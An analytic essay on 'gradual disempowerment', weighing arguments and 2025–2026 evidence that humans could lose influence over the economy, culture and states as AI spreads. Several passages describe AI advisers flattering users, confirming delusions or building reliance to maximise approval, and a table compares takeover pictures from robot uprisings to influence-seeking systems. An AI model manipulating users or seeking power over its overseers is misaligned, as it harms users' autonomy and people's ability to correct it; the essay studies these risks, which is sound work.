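A made-up economy shows how one can turn into the other. At first it produces 100 units a year, and people direct all of it. They spend 60 on basics such as food, housing and heating, which leaves 40 for everything else. AI then raises output to 1,000, but people direct only 15% of that, or 150. AI systems direct the other 850 towards goals such as growth and market share. Whether people are better off depends on the price of basics:

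| | People command | Basics cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| With AI, prices unchanged | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| With AI, basics cost twice as much | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| With AI, basics cost three times as much | 150 | 180 | −30 |

If prices stay the same, people have more than twice as much to spend on other things. Most would think the change had gone well, although 85% of the economy no longer responds to them. Once basics cost a little over 1.8 times as much, people are worse off than at the start. At 2.5 times, basics take their whole income, and beyond that they cannot afford them.

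Prices might rise because everyone is bidding for the same land and energy, and the AI-run part of the economy has nearly six times as much to bid with. One of Kulveit's co-authors has compared people in this position to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. The monkeys have honest human lawyers and some investments, but developers keep outbidding them until they have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent.

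Prices could also fall. AI might make energy abundant and food much cheaper to grow, and only land is fixed in supply, so the example doesn't predict starvation. It does show that a high income gives little protection to people who have lost control of whatever determines prices, and that they could find this out only after years of rising living standards.

### If humans own everything

The example assumed that AI systems direct wealth for their own purposes, but Davidson thinks the argument never properly explains how this would happen. People may stop earning wages, but by default they will still own the factories, the computers and the AI systems. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can quickly build more of it. The systems would then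 have nothing left to save. If wages stay higher, governments can tax them at more than 50%.

Suppose humans own all the capital in the made-up economy, so the whole 1,000 goes to them. There are 100 people, and before AI each had an income of 1 and spent 0.6 on basics. Now ten of them own everything and receive 100 each. Humanity's share is 100%, even though the other 90 people have no income.

A tax of 15% on the owners would give each of the other 90 people about 1.67, which is more than they had before. If the price of basics then tripled to 1.8 per person, the tax would have to rise to 16.2% to cover them. The owners could easily afford it, but the 90 would depend on a tax they could no longer bargain for by offering or withholding their work.

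Davidson draws much the same conclusion. He expects the intelligence curse to lead to power concentration, in which a few people keep control and most others lose it. He accepts that this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power, because the people at the top let markets and competition take their course. But he disputes the claim that those people would lose control as well. He guesses that a catastrophe in which *all* humans lose power, even though technical alignment has been solved, is a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

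He also suggests a remedy for the other 90. The state could tax AI once to give everybody some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new act of generosity every year. That income would still depend on the state to enforce the rules, and Kulveit's reply begins with this point.

In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit argued that property rights seem solid in Britain or the United States only because a state enforces them, and that much more would depend on this enforcement if everyone lived off investments or taxes on AI. Davidson objected that people already depend on it completely. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

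David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, described to 80,000 Hours how people might live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Their only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more, so many would become full-time activists. He added that the resources that keep one "legacy human" alive could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings, whom many people might find more sympathetic and morally better than humans.

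### Kings and aristocrats

Someone can own an AI system without controlling it. Mowshowitz thinks the economist Tyler Cowen missed this in his response to the paper, because Cowen assumed that humans would own every AI system and therefore control it. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems act autonomously to stay competitive, as the boards do in Critch's production web.

Kulveit gave the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud made a similar point about the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out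 on an enormous new source of wealth.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted more limits, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way peacefully because they knew the alternative. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like an AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest.

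The aristocrats are a better example of a quiet decline, but they do not show that all humans could lose control, because the new wealth went to other people, who owned the factories. If the same thing happened with AI, landowners and pensioners might lose out to whoever owned the AI companies, which is the power concentration Davidson expects. Kulveit still needs to explain why those owners would lose control too.

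One possible reason, which Kulveit gives, is that the person nominally in charge of an institution often has to do what keeps it strong. He therefore thinks it a mistake to imagine a few dozen people controlling a state or a large corporation. He asked whom a government's AI systems would obey. If they served the state in general, officials would end up approving decisions that nobody had really made. If they served the president personally, a republic would have become a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would fight. Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. He added that if the systems did serve the state, they ought to pursue its formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

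Culture is another possible reason. Davidson argues that people with money will decide what culture is worth making, and that those who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly while others copy those who thrive. Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He claimed that anonymous accounts run by people with almost no money already influence what some of the world's richest people believe. He is right that wealth does not protect a person from bad ideas. But Davidson noted that humans will own the AI systems that produce the content, so for it to mislead them, the owners would have to be careless about what their own systems were producing.

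### Would it be enough to align each AI with its user?

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "aligned". Kulveit calls a system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants in a way that is not egregiously bad. He believes people could lose control even if every AI system met this standard. He accepts that people would not lose control if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but nobody is close to building that. Davidson replied that if AI systems met even the lower standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

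His reasoning resembles Christiano's reply to the production web. Honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies that they were about to lose power, and these leaders would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson adds that they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive. Like Christiano's, the argument is strongest for people who already hold power.

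A critic on the forum LessWrong, where the paper prompted a long debate, went further and argued that no agreement would be necessary. Shareholders and board members want to keep their power, so they would instruct their AI systems to protect it. In the critic's view, these systems could copy whatever strategy an uncontrolled system would use to gain resources, so each person would keep roughly their starting share.

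One of the paper's authors replied with a thought experiment in which two teams of humans and AI systems compete and only the stronger one survives. The first team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second asks for the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. He predicted that the first team would survive but its humans would lose power.

The result depends on what staying in charge costs. Suppose the first team doubles in size every year. If the second team's humans check every important decision, they may slow it down to 50% growth a year, and after ten years it will have only about 5% of the two teams' combined size. But if they let the AI run the business and simply reserve enough for their own needs to cut growth from 100% to 99%, they will still have nearly 49%. The critic had the second arrangement in mind. He thought keeping humans alive would be very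 cheap, since feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output. (Others replied that people want to do more than eat.)

The humans who keep 49% have kept their wealth by giving up their checks on the AI, so their control depends on whether it is as loyal as they think. If it is, they are still in control in the sense that matters to Davidson, because they can decide what the wealth is ultimately used for. But if its goals have drifted slightly from theirs, they have no independent way to notice. The critic's argument therefore holds only if the AI meets a very high standard of alignment and there is good evidence that it does. Rivals who skipped gathering that evidence would have an advantage.

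Honest advice may also fail to produce agreement. Another author asked readers to imagine several small states in an arms race, each with its own superintelligent diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might find cleverer ways to commit themselves to threats. A state with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick. He thought the main question was whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He was not certain of the answer, and no evidence settles it.

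People also have to want the advice. In the discussion of Davidson's post, a defender of the paper asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. A leader who surrounds himself with flatterers could choose an AI that flatters him too.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their systems for customers. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Over time, customers come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own pursuits, or that nothing beyond the next 20 years matters. Eventually, anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use systems that keep more than 99% of the value they produce for goals nobody shares. Hundreds of officials, executives and owners would have to agree to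 stop this, but they distrust one another and cannot let others verify their AI systems without exposing their own secrets.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, and saw it as a coherent threat from AI that is misaligned but does not seek power. But he doubted that beliefs would change so much, partly because cultures often change when an older generation dies, and people in this future might live very long lives. Someone replied that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, once they have stopped working and lost touch, and on that view all of humanity could end up in a kind of retirement.

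The debate has not produced a convincing mechanism for the paper's most extreme claim, that every human could lose control even if AI is well aligned. But both sides accept the more modest claim that most people could lose their influence if nobody needs their work. Even the critic who was most confident that some humans would stay in power added that this should not reassure the typical person.

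### Waiting until the problems appear

Davidson also questions whether gradual disempowerment deserves much attention yet. Warning signs of an AI takeover or a coup might come too late, and a powerful opponent would be working against any response. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, would happen in the open, so people would understand it far better once it had started, and they could use AI to respond. Slight misalignment might also be temporary, because millions of slightly misaligned AI systems could work on alignment for years at more than 100 times human speed.

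This argument is weaker if the early stages don't look like a problem. In the made-up economy, people are richer than ever at that point, as the second row of the table shows. A politician who proposed giving up some of that wealth to protect human influence would have little evidence of harm to cite.

People may also lose the ability to reverse course before they want to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable way to operate without it. If a hospital's AI manages its supplies, rotas and records, and everyone who knew how to do this by hand has left, the off switch still works but nobody dares to press it. The paper recommends maintaining independent fallback systems, keeping staff who have the necessary skills, and rehearsing the return to human operation.

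Mowshowitz separates the time when people die from the time when they can no longer prevent it. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. These are guesses, but the distinction is sound. "Gradual" is also a relative term, since one summary that Mowshowitz discusses imagined the whole process taking five to ten years.

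Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Mowshowitz is sceptical of most of these proposals. An AI system barred from owning property could pay a person to hold the property for it. A human overseer is unlikely to object to a decision they do not understand if they will lose their job for slowing things down. If one country imposes such rules, business may move to another.

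Some of these measures can wait. Nobody can design a good tax on AI-run companies before seeing how they behave. But the token tax paper argues that governments should pass such a tax while they still have an incentive to share the proceeds. Acting early also makes sense for fallback systems and human skills, which are far easier to keep than to rebuild. Davidson's case for waiting is therefore much stronger for the details of policy than for preserving the ability to change direction.

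### Would people put up with it?

In all of these scenarios, people adapt, compete or fail to agree, but they hardly ever fight back. The philosopher Petr Jedlička considers this their main weakness. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe positive feedback, in which each change makes the next one more likely, but leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes opposition that slows or reverses it. In his view, they treat people as onlookers to a history driven by technology.

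Jedlička gives many examples of opposition. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, people have held hunger strikes against AI companies, tried to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI in creative work. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to win it back.

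Jedlička expects AI to divide society. People whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI loyalists", opposed by a resistance movement of people AI has pushed aside. The European Union, China and the United States would also differ, because their institutions are very different. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the *expected* arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then prevent the outcome it describes.

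Kulveit and colleagues answer this by arguing that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", much as companies with human staff lose out in the production web. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution only in passing and assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

His own examples partly support their answer. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A weaver who smashed one loom left the loom in the next town intact, so the owner of the smashed loom fell behind. The American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI. They bargained with all the major studios at once, so no studio gained by holding out for weaker rules. Competition puts anyone who resists alone at a disadvantage, but it has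 much less effect on a rule that binds every competitor.

The screenwriters also won because the studios still needed them. A strike is the clearest example of implicit control, and it stops working once the employer can do without the strikers. The same is true of mutinies and tax revolts. Jedlička's negative feedback is therefore strongest early on, when people have the most leverage but the least reason to use it, and weakens as AI takes over their work. This timing, which he does not discuss, is the best reason to think that even fierce opposition could fail.

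The 2026 campaigns to slow AI development test both views. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. These reactions came before AI had displaced most workers, and they are the kind Jedlička says the slow scenarios omit.

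But the form of these appeals fits the other side's account of competition. The employees asked governments to help everyone slow down together, rather than asking their own companies to stop alone. That request makes sense only if they expected a company that slowed down by itself to lose ground. Even supporting a common slowdown carried legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that same month, alleging that public support for one by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors.

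## Evidence on whether human influence is declining

If gradual disempowerment would happen in the open, as Davidson expects, people should be able to find evidence of it while they can still respond. But wider use of AI does not by itself mean that people are losing influence. Four stages need separating, and a town council can illustrate them:

- *Use.* The council has an AI system draft its budget.
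- *Reliance.* Nobody at the council can draft a budget without it any more.
- *Loss of influence.* Residents keep electing councillors who promise better buses, but the budget never includes more money for them.
- *Irreversible loss.* Residents and councillors try to take the decision back and fail.

AI use is the easiest indicator to measure, and it is growing quickly. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) found that the share of Canadian workers using generative AI rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025. Liang's *How AI is changing the workplace* (2026) describes a later survey in which the share was 35.9% for the year before March 2026, ranging from 16.3% in hotels and restaurants to 65.6% in professional and technical services. These figures don't show whether the workers could still do their jobs without AI.

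### People who let Claude decide

Reliance is harder to observe, because it depends on what someone would have done without the AI. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

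They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

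The definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "disempowerment." Losing a skill counts only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Under this definition, even a prisoner is empowered if they understand their situation and act authentically within it.

The researchers usually couldn't see what users valued or did afterwards, so they mainly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of the three problems. A small Claude model first discarded conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. For example, asking whether to send a message now is mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. In a validation test, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, so it could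 still have confused moderate with severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common, and it varied greatly by topic:

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
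| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | under 1% |

Users mostly asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and they rarely objected to them. Some had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

About 0.048% of conversations showed signs of actual harm involving users' beliefs, and 0.018% showed signs of actual harm involving their actions. Some users ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. The true rates are probably higher, since users who regret taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

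To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, especially from around June 2025, both overall and within the riskiest topics. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and they could not identify a cause.

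One mundane possibility is that better models attract fewer complaints about simple failures. Suppose 50 out of 100 ratings are such complaints and 5 come from conversations with disempowerment potential. If the complaints fall to 10 and nothing else changes, those 5 ratings rise from 5% of the total to more than 8%.

Users gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. This was true even when they had visibly adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Training models directly on such ratings could therefore encourage the problem. A model that Anthropic had trained to predict human preferences did better on 360 artificial prompts, but still did not reliably discourage disempowering answers.

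The study is good evidence that people rely heavily on Claude for personal judgements in a small share of conversations, and that this sometimes does harm. It is much weaker evidence that people are losing influence over society, because it covers only one company's product and does not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. It also does not compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or self-help books, which can flatter and mislead people too.

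Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to gradual disempowerment. People who work with AI may outcompete those who work without it. If AI-assisted work reflects people's own values less, economic and cultural life could drift away from human values before machines replace anyone.

### How an adviser could gain influence

A study of single conversations can't show whether reliance grows with use. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) worked out mathematically what would follow if it does. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. They are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way alone.

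In the model, *ε* is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. Each message changes the fraction:

*next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)*

The number *η* measures how much a message builds reliance, and *δ* measures how quickly reliance fades. *η* is high for flattering messages and zero for a plain helpful answer. The main assumption is that the adviser's own messages determine how much the person relies on it. Oberman also assumes that people give more approval to an adviser they already rely on.

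Now suppose developers have trained the adviser to collect as much approval as possible. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it immediately loses 0.1 of approval, but it also raises *ε* from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. Each round of delay reduces the value of approval by 5%, and reliance does not fade within a session.

In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains are worth 0.097, which is less than the loss from building reliance, so the best strategy is simply to answer. In a session of 16 rounds, the gains are worth 0.102, and building reliance is the better strategy. If the relationship never ends, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows the advice about 47% of the time.

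The result implies that a developer can't just check at launch that people don't rely much on a system, because later conversations will change how much they rely on it. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, provided that the user's reliance also resets. An enforced limit on reliance caps how much control a person can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes the effects of bad advice the person has already followed.

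These results come from a model, and the switch at 16 rounds depends on invented numbers. The model also leaves out that people often use advice to make a better plan. For example, a driver told to take a detour might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. If *δ* is above zero, reliance fades once the adviser stops encouraging it, so the model does not imply that the loss is irreversible.

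The high ratings in the Claude study fit Oberman's assumption about approval. But the study compares different conversations, so it doesn't show that a person's approval rises as their reliance grows. Researchers would have to follow the same users for months to test that.

### Can AI change people's minds?

AI can also influence people who do not rely on it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

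Persuasion in everyday use may be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. When a user brought up a certain economic policy, a chatbot secretly argued against the user's position. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

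The two studies are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive AI can be when persuasion is its task, while the covert chatbot argued only when its subject came up. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if most voters used a chatbot that always argued for the same side. But rival chatbots might cancel each other out, as rival newspapers often do.

Neither experiment measured an irreversible loss of influence. If one conversation can shift opinion by 21 points, another might shift it back. In both experiments, people also chose what the AI argued for. When a party or company uses AI this way, some people gain influence over others, which is a step towards concentrating power. AI persuasion would be evidence that humans in general are losing influence only if nobody decided what the AI promoted.

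### Fewer openings for young workers

Employment data bear on implicit control, the influence people have because institutions need their work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, used US payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had grown by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

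Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were mainly in jobs where AI tends to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising in jobs where AI mostly helps people work. Young people also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge acquired through practice.

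Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology companies or allow for rising interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the differences also began before generative AI was in wide use, and national surveys show smaller gaps.

In France, *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, also found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts had ended as well, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies. A company can keep the same number of employees while offering fewer openings if people stay longer.

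Canadian researchers disagree about whether AI is reducing hiring. MoneySense covered a Statistics Canada study published in November 2026 under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported that month that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Bank of Canada compared how often the workers most and least exposed to AI found jobs. According to The Logic, the gap widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, while the two groups lost or left jobs at almost the same rate. The Bank's researchers called these results early signals and did not attribute them to AI alone.

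If youth hiring fell even in jobs where AI can do little of the work, something other than AI must be part of the explanation. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, had already suggested adjustment after the pandemic, population changes and trade tensions with the United States as possible causes. AI could still explain why hiring fell further in jobs more exposed to it, as it did in France.

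In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe, so Norway should have been one of the first countries there to show any effect on young workers' jobs. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reported that researchers in Norway had used three methods and found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable. High use therefore doesn't directly reduce jobs for young people, at least at first.

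Based on these studies, AI has probably reduced job openings for some young people, but nobody has established by how much. Applicants have less bargaining power when employers need fewer of them, so this is some evidence that the group has lost influence. It is not evidence that the loss is irreversible, because employers could start hiring again, though waiting might make that harder. Experienced workers gained their practical knowledge by starting as beginners, so an occupation that takes on no beginners for 15 years may have few people left who can do the work without AI.

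### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits for US employees made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. The International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that the share was on course to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

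Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of roughly 60%. The 49.6% figure covers only employees, so the gap between the two does not show that workers lost ten percentage points. Broader measures of the labour share usually add an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work, and some also divide by a smaller total that leaves out taxes on production.

Made-up but realistic figures show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which employees receive 50, self-employed people earn 6 from their work, and 7 goes to taxes on production. The employees' share is 50%. The broader labour share includes self-employed earnings and excludes those taxes from total income, so it is 56 out of 93, or 60%. Both figures describe the same economy in the same year, so only a change in the same measure over time can show a decline.

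Workers' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls, if total income rises faster. Relative disempowerment would look like this at first, but so would a profitable boom, and we can't tell from the share alone how much of the change is due to AI.

The rest of the income includes profits, rents and interest, which still go to human owners. The record low is therefore better evidence of a shift of income from workers to owners than of humanity losing control of the economy.

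### What would count against gradual disempowerment?

In ordinary technological change, machines take over some tasks and some people lose by it, but people find other work and remain able to change the rules. Much of the evidence so far fits this as well as it fits gradual disempowerment. The two accounts make different predictions about what happens later:

| Observation | Ordinary technological change | Gradual disempowerment |
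|---|---|---|
| More people use AI | Expected | Expected |
| Young people find fewer openings in exposed jobs | Expected for a time, until other work appears | Expected to spread to older workers and other jobs |
| Workers' share of income falls | Possible, and it may recover | Expected, with no lasting recovery |
| An institution tries to work without AI | It can, at a cost | The cost rises until it can't |
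| Voters want a different policy | They get it about as often as before | They get it less and less often |

The last two rows best distinguish the accounts, but none of the studies above measured them. Unauthorised actions by AI models don't provide the missing evidence, because they concern control of a machine. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can still turn down a more capable system, but a single case doesn't establish a trend.

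Direct tests would give better evidence. Suppose an office overrules 10% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2% the next. The system may have improved, or people may have stopped checking. The office could find out by planting known errors. If staff used to catch 80% of them and now catch 30%, they are relying on the system and checking it less. A hospital could run its rota by hand for a day each year and record how long it takes. If that takes longer every year, it would suggest growing dependence, while no change would be evidence against it.

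Influence over governments is harder to measure. Researchers could compare places where the state gets most of its revenue from AI companies with places where it still depends on taxing wages. The gradual disempowerment account predicts that budgets will respond less to elections in the first group. If budgets respond equally in both groups for many years, that would be strong evidence against the claim that governments serve people because they need people's work.

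Supporters of the argument have to commit to such tests in advance. They expect people to become richer in the early stages, so they can't fairly count both prosperity and hardship as evidence for it. If institutions had used AI heavily for a decade and could still run without it at a reasonable cost, and elections still changed what governments did, the argument would be seriously weakened, even if AI had eliminated many jobs.

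## Who acts, and do people still matter?

Tests like these could detect gradual disempowerment, but they would give no warning of a robot uprising. The accounts of catastrophe differ in who or what acts and in what becomes of people, so no single test or remedy covers them all:

| Picture | Who or what acts | Does anything intend the outcome? | Part humans play | Speed | Would people notice? | Would aligning each AI prevent it? |
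|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uprising | One hostile machine | Yes | Enemy | Sudden | Yes | Yes |
| Paperclip maker | One indifferent system | It pursues paperclips; deaths are a means or a side effect | Obstacle and raw material | Probably fast | Perhaps too late | Yes |
| Industrial accident | An AI system and the people who put it in charge | No | Bystanders, sometimes contributors | Sudden | Yes | Not always; an aligned system can still blunder |
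| Perfect storm | Many AI systems, criminals, companies and states | No, though people intend some of the smaller harms | Contributors and victims | Years, then a sudden collapse | Each harm, but perhaps not the total | No |
| Institutions chasing easy measures | Companies and governments using AI | No | Voters and investors whose choices stop working | Years | Many would sense it but disagree | Only if AI serves what people really want |
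| Influence-seeking systems | Many AI systems | Each seeks power, without a shared plan | Overseers, then obstacles | Slow build-up, sudden breakdown | Mostly at the breakdown | Yes |
| Production web | Competing automated companies | No | Owners and customers no longer needed | Years or decades | Yes, but too late | Disputed |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition in the economy, culture and the state | No | Participants no longer needed | Years or decades | The change, but perhaps not the loss | Disputed |
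| Power concentration | A few people with obedient AI | Sometimes | A few rulers; the rest no longer needed | Fast in a coup, slow through markets | Usually | No |
| Voluntary handover | People who choose it | Yes | Decision-makers, perhaps for the last time | One decision or many | Yes | No, but it would make the result better |

Aligning each AI system helps most when the system's own goal drives the outcome, as with the paperclip maker, and least when people use obedient systems against one another. Power concentration may even depend on a kind of alignment, because a ruler who wants to do without soldiers needs machines that follow orders. Critch and Kulveit disagree with Christiano and Davidson on the two disputed entries, partly because the two sides expect different things of an "aligned" system.

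### Enemies, and people nobody needs

In an uprising, humans matter because they can stop the machine. Skynet hunts the survivors because they can still fight. The damage they could do gives them something to bargain with, even if they have nothing else. In the production web and in gradual disempowerment, machines don't have to defeat anyone. Factories, courts and armies run whether or not people cooperate, so refusing to cooperate gives people no leverage.

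In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks why an AI system that seeks power would bother to control people. It might want their labour, or it might need to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system below that range is too weak to control people. A system above it does every job better than they do and has little to fear from them, so it would gain little by controlling them.

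The robot-uprising picture belongs inside the zone, since an AI has reason to fight a war against humans only while they are a threat. Bales leaves open whether the zone exists, because any system strong enough to overpower humanity might already be too strong to need anything from people. A system might also pass through the zone as it improved, controlling people for a time and then leaving them alone.

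People may be unsafe even if an AI leaves them alone. Bales points out that a system far more capable than people might change the world in ways that harm them, and would have one less reason to avoid doing so. The paperclip maker is in this position once nobody can switch it off.

Even inside the zone, force may not be the best way for a system to get what it needs. People would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and might ally with the attacker's rivals. Paying for human work could be cheaper and less risky, and trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. Bales adds that trade can give one side power over the other, as critics have said of China's Belt and Road Initiative. Trade also protects people only while they have something to sell, which they no longer do in the accounts where humans lose control gradually.

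### Three ways to matter

"Do people still matter?" can be asked in three senses:

- *Causal importance.* Institutions need people in order to work.
- *Political importance.* People can decide what happens, and their decisions take effect.
- *Moral importance.* Whoever or whatever makes the decisions takes people's welfare into account. (Their welfare matters even if nobody takes it into account, but only the second of these can change.)

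A group can lose its economic role, its political power or its moral importance and keep the other two. Few employers need pensioners, but pensioners vote, and governments spend a great deal on looking after them. Some countries depend on foreign workers and protect them by law but give them no vote. Moral importance is the hardest to lose on its own, because people with the power to decide usually look after themselves. It could still happen in a sect that depends on its members' work and decides everything by their vote, if all the members believed that their own suffering counted for nothing. Their decisions would then ignore their own welfare.

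Losing causal importance is not necessarily bad, and many people would be delighted if nobody needed them at work. The danger is that the need for people has helped to secure the other two kinds of importance. Pensioners show only partly what life would be like without that support, because they live among workers who have reasons to keep pensions generous. Those workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. A population in which nobody worked would have no such workers on its side.

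### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales's three forms of disempowerment make it easier to say what people would lose. They rest on a distinction between *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, and *power-to*, the ability to do a broad range of things oneself.

Having power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and for their benefit. *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, for example because the holder can ignore their interests. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the power to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

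Bales uses these terms to expose a gap in the common argument that AI will gain power and people must therefore lose it. The conclusion follows if power means domination, since nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but not if it means power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients may be able to do more too. Instrumental convergence predicts only that AI systems would seek power-to, because it helps with many different goals. The argument needs a further step to show why people would end up with less.

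Bales offers two such steps. First, a system might acquire scarce things, such as land, and leave less for everyone else, though if it instead invented a better way of mining, there could be more for everybody. Second, a system might use its power in ways that hurt people, by controlling them or making the world less fit for them to live in.

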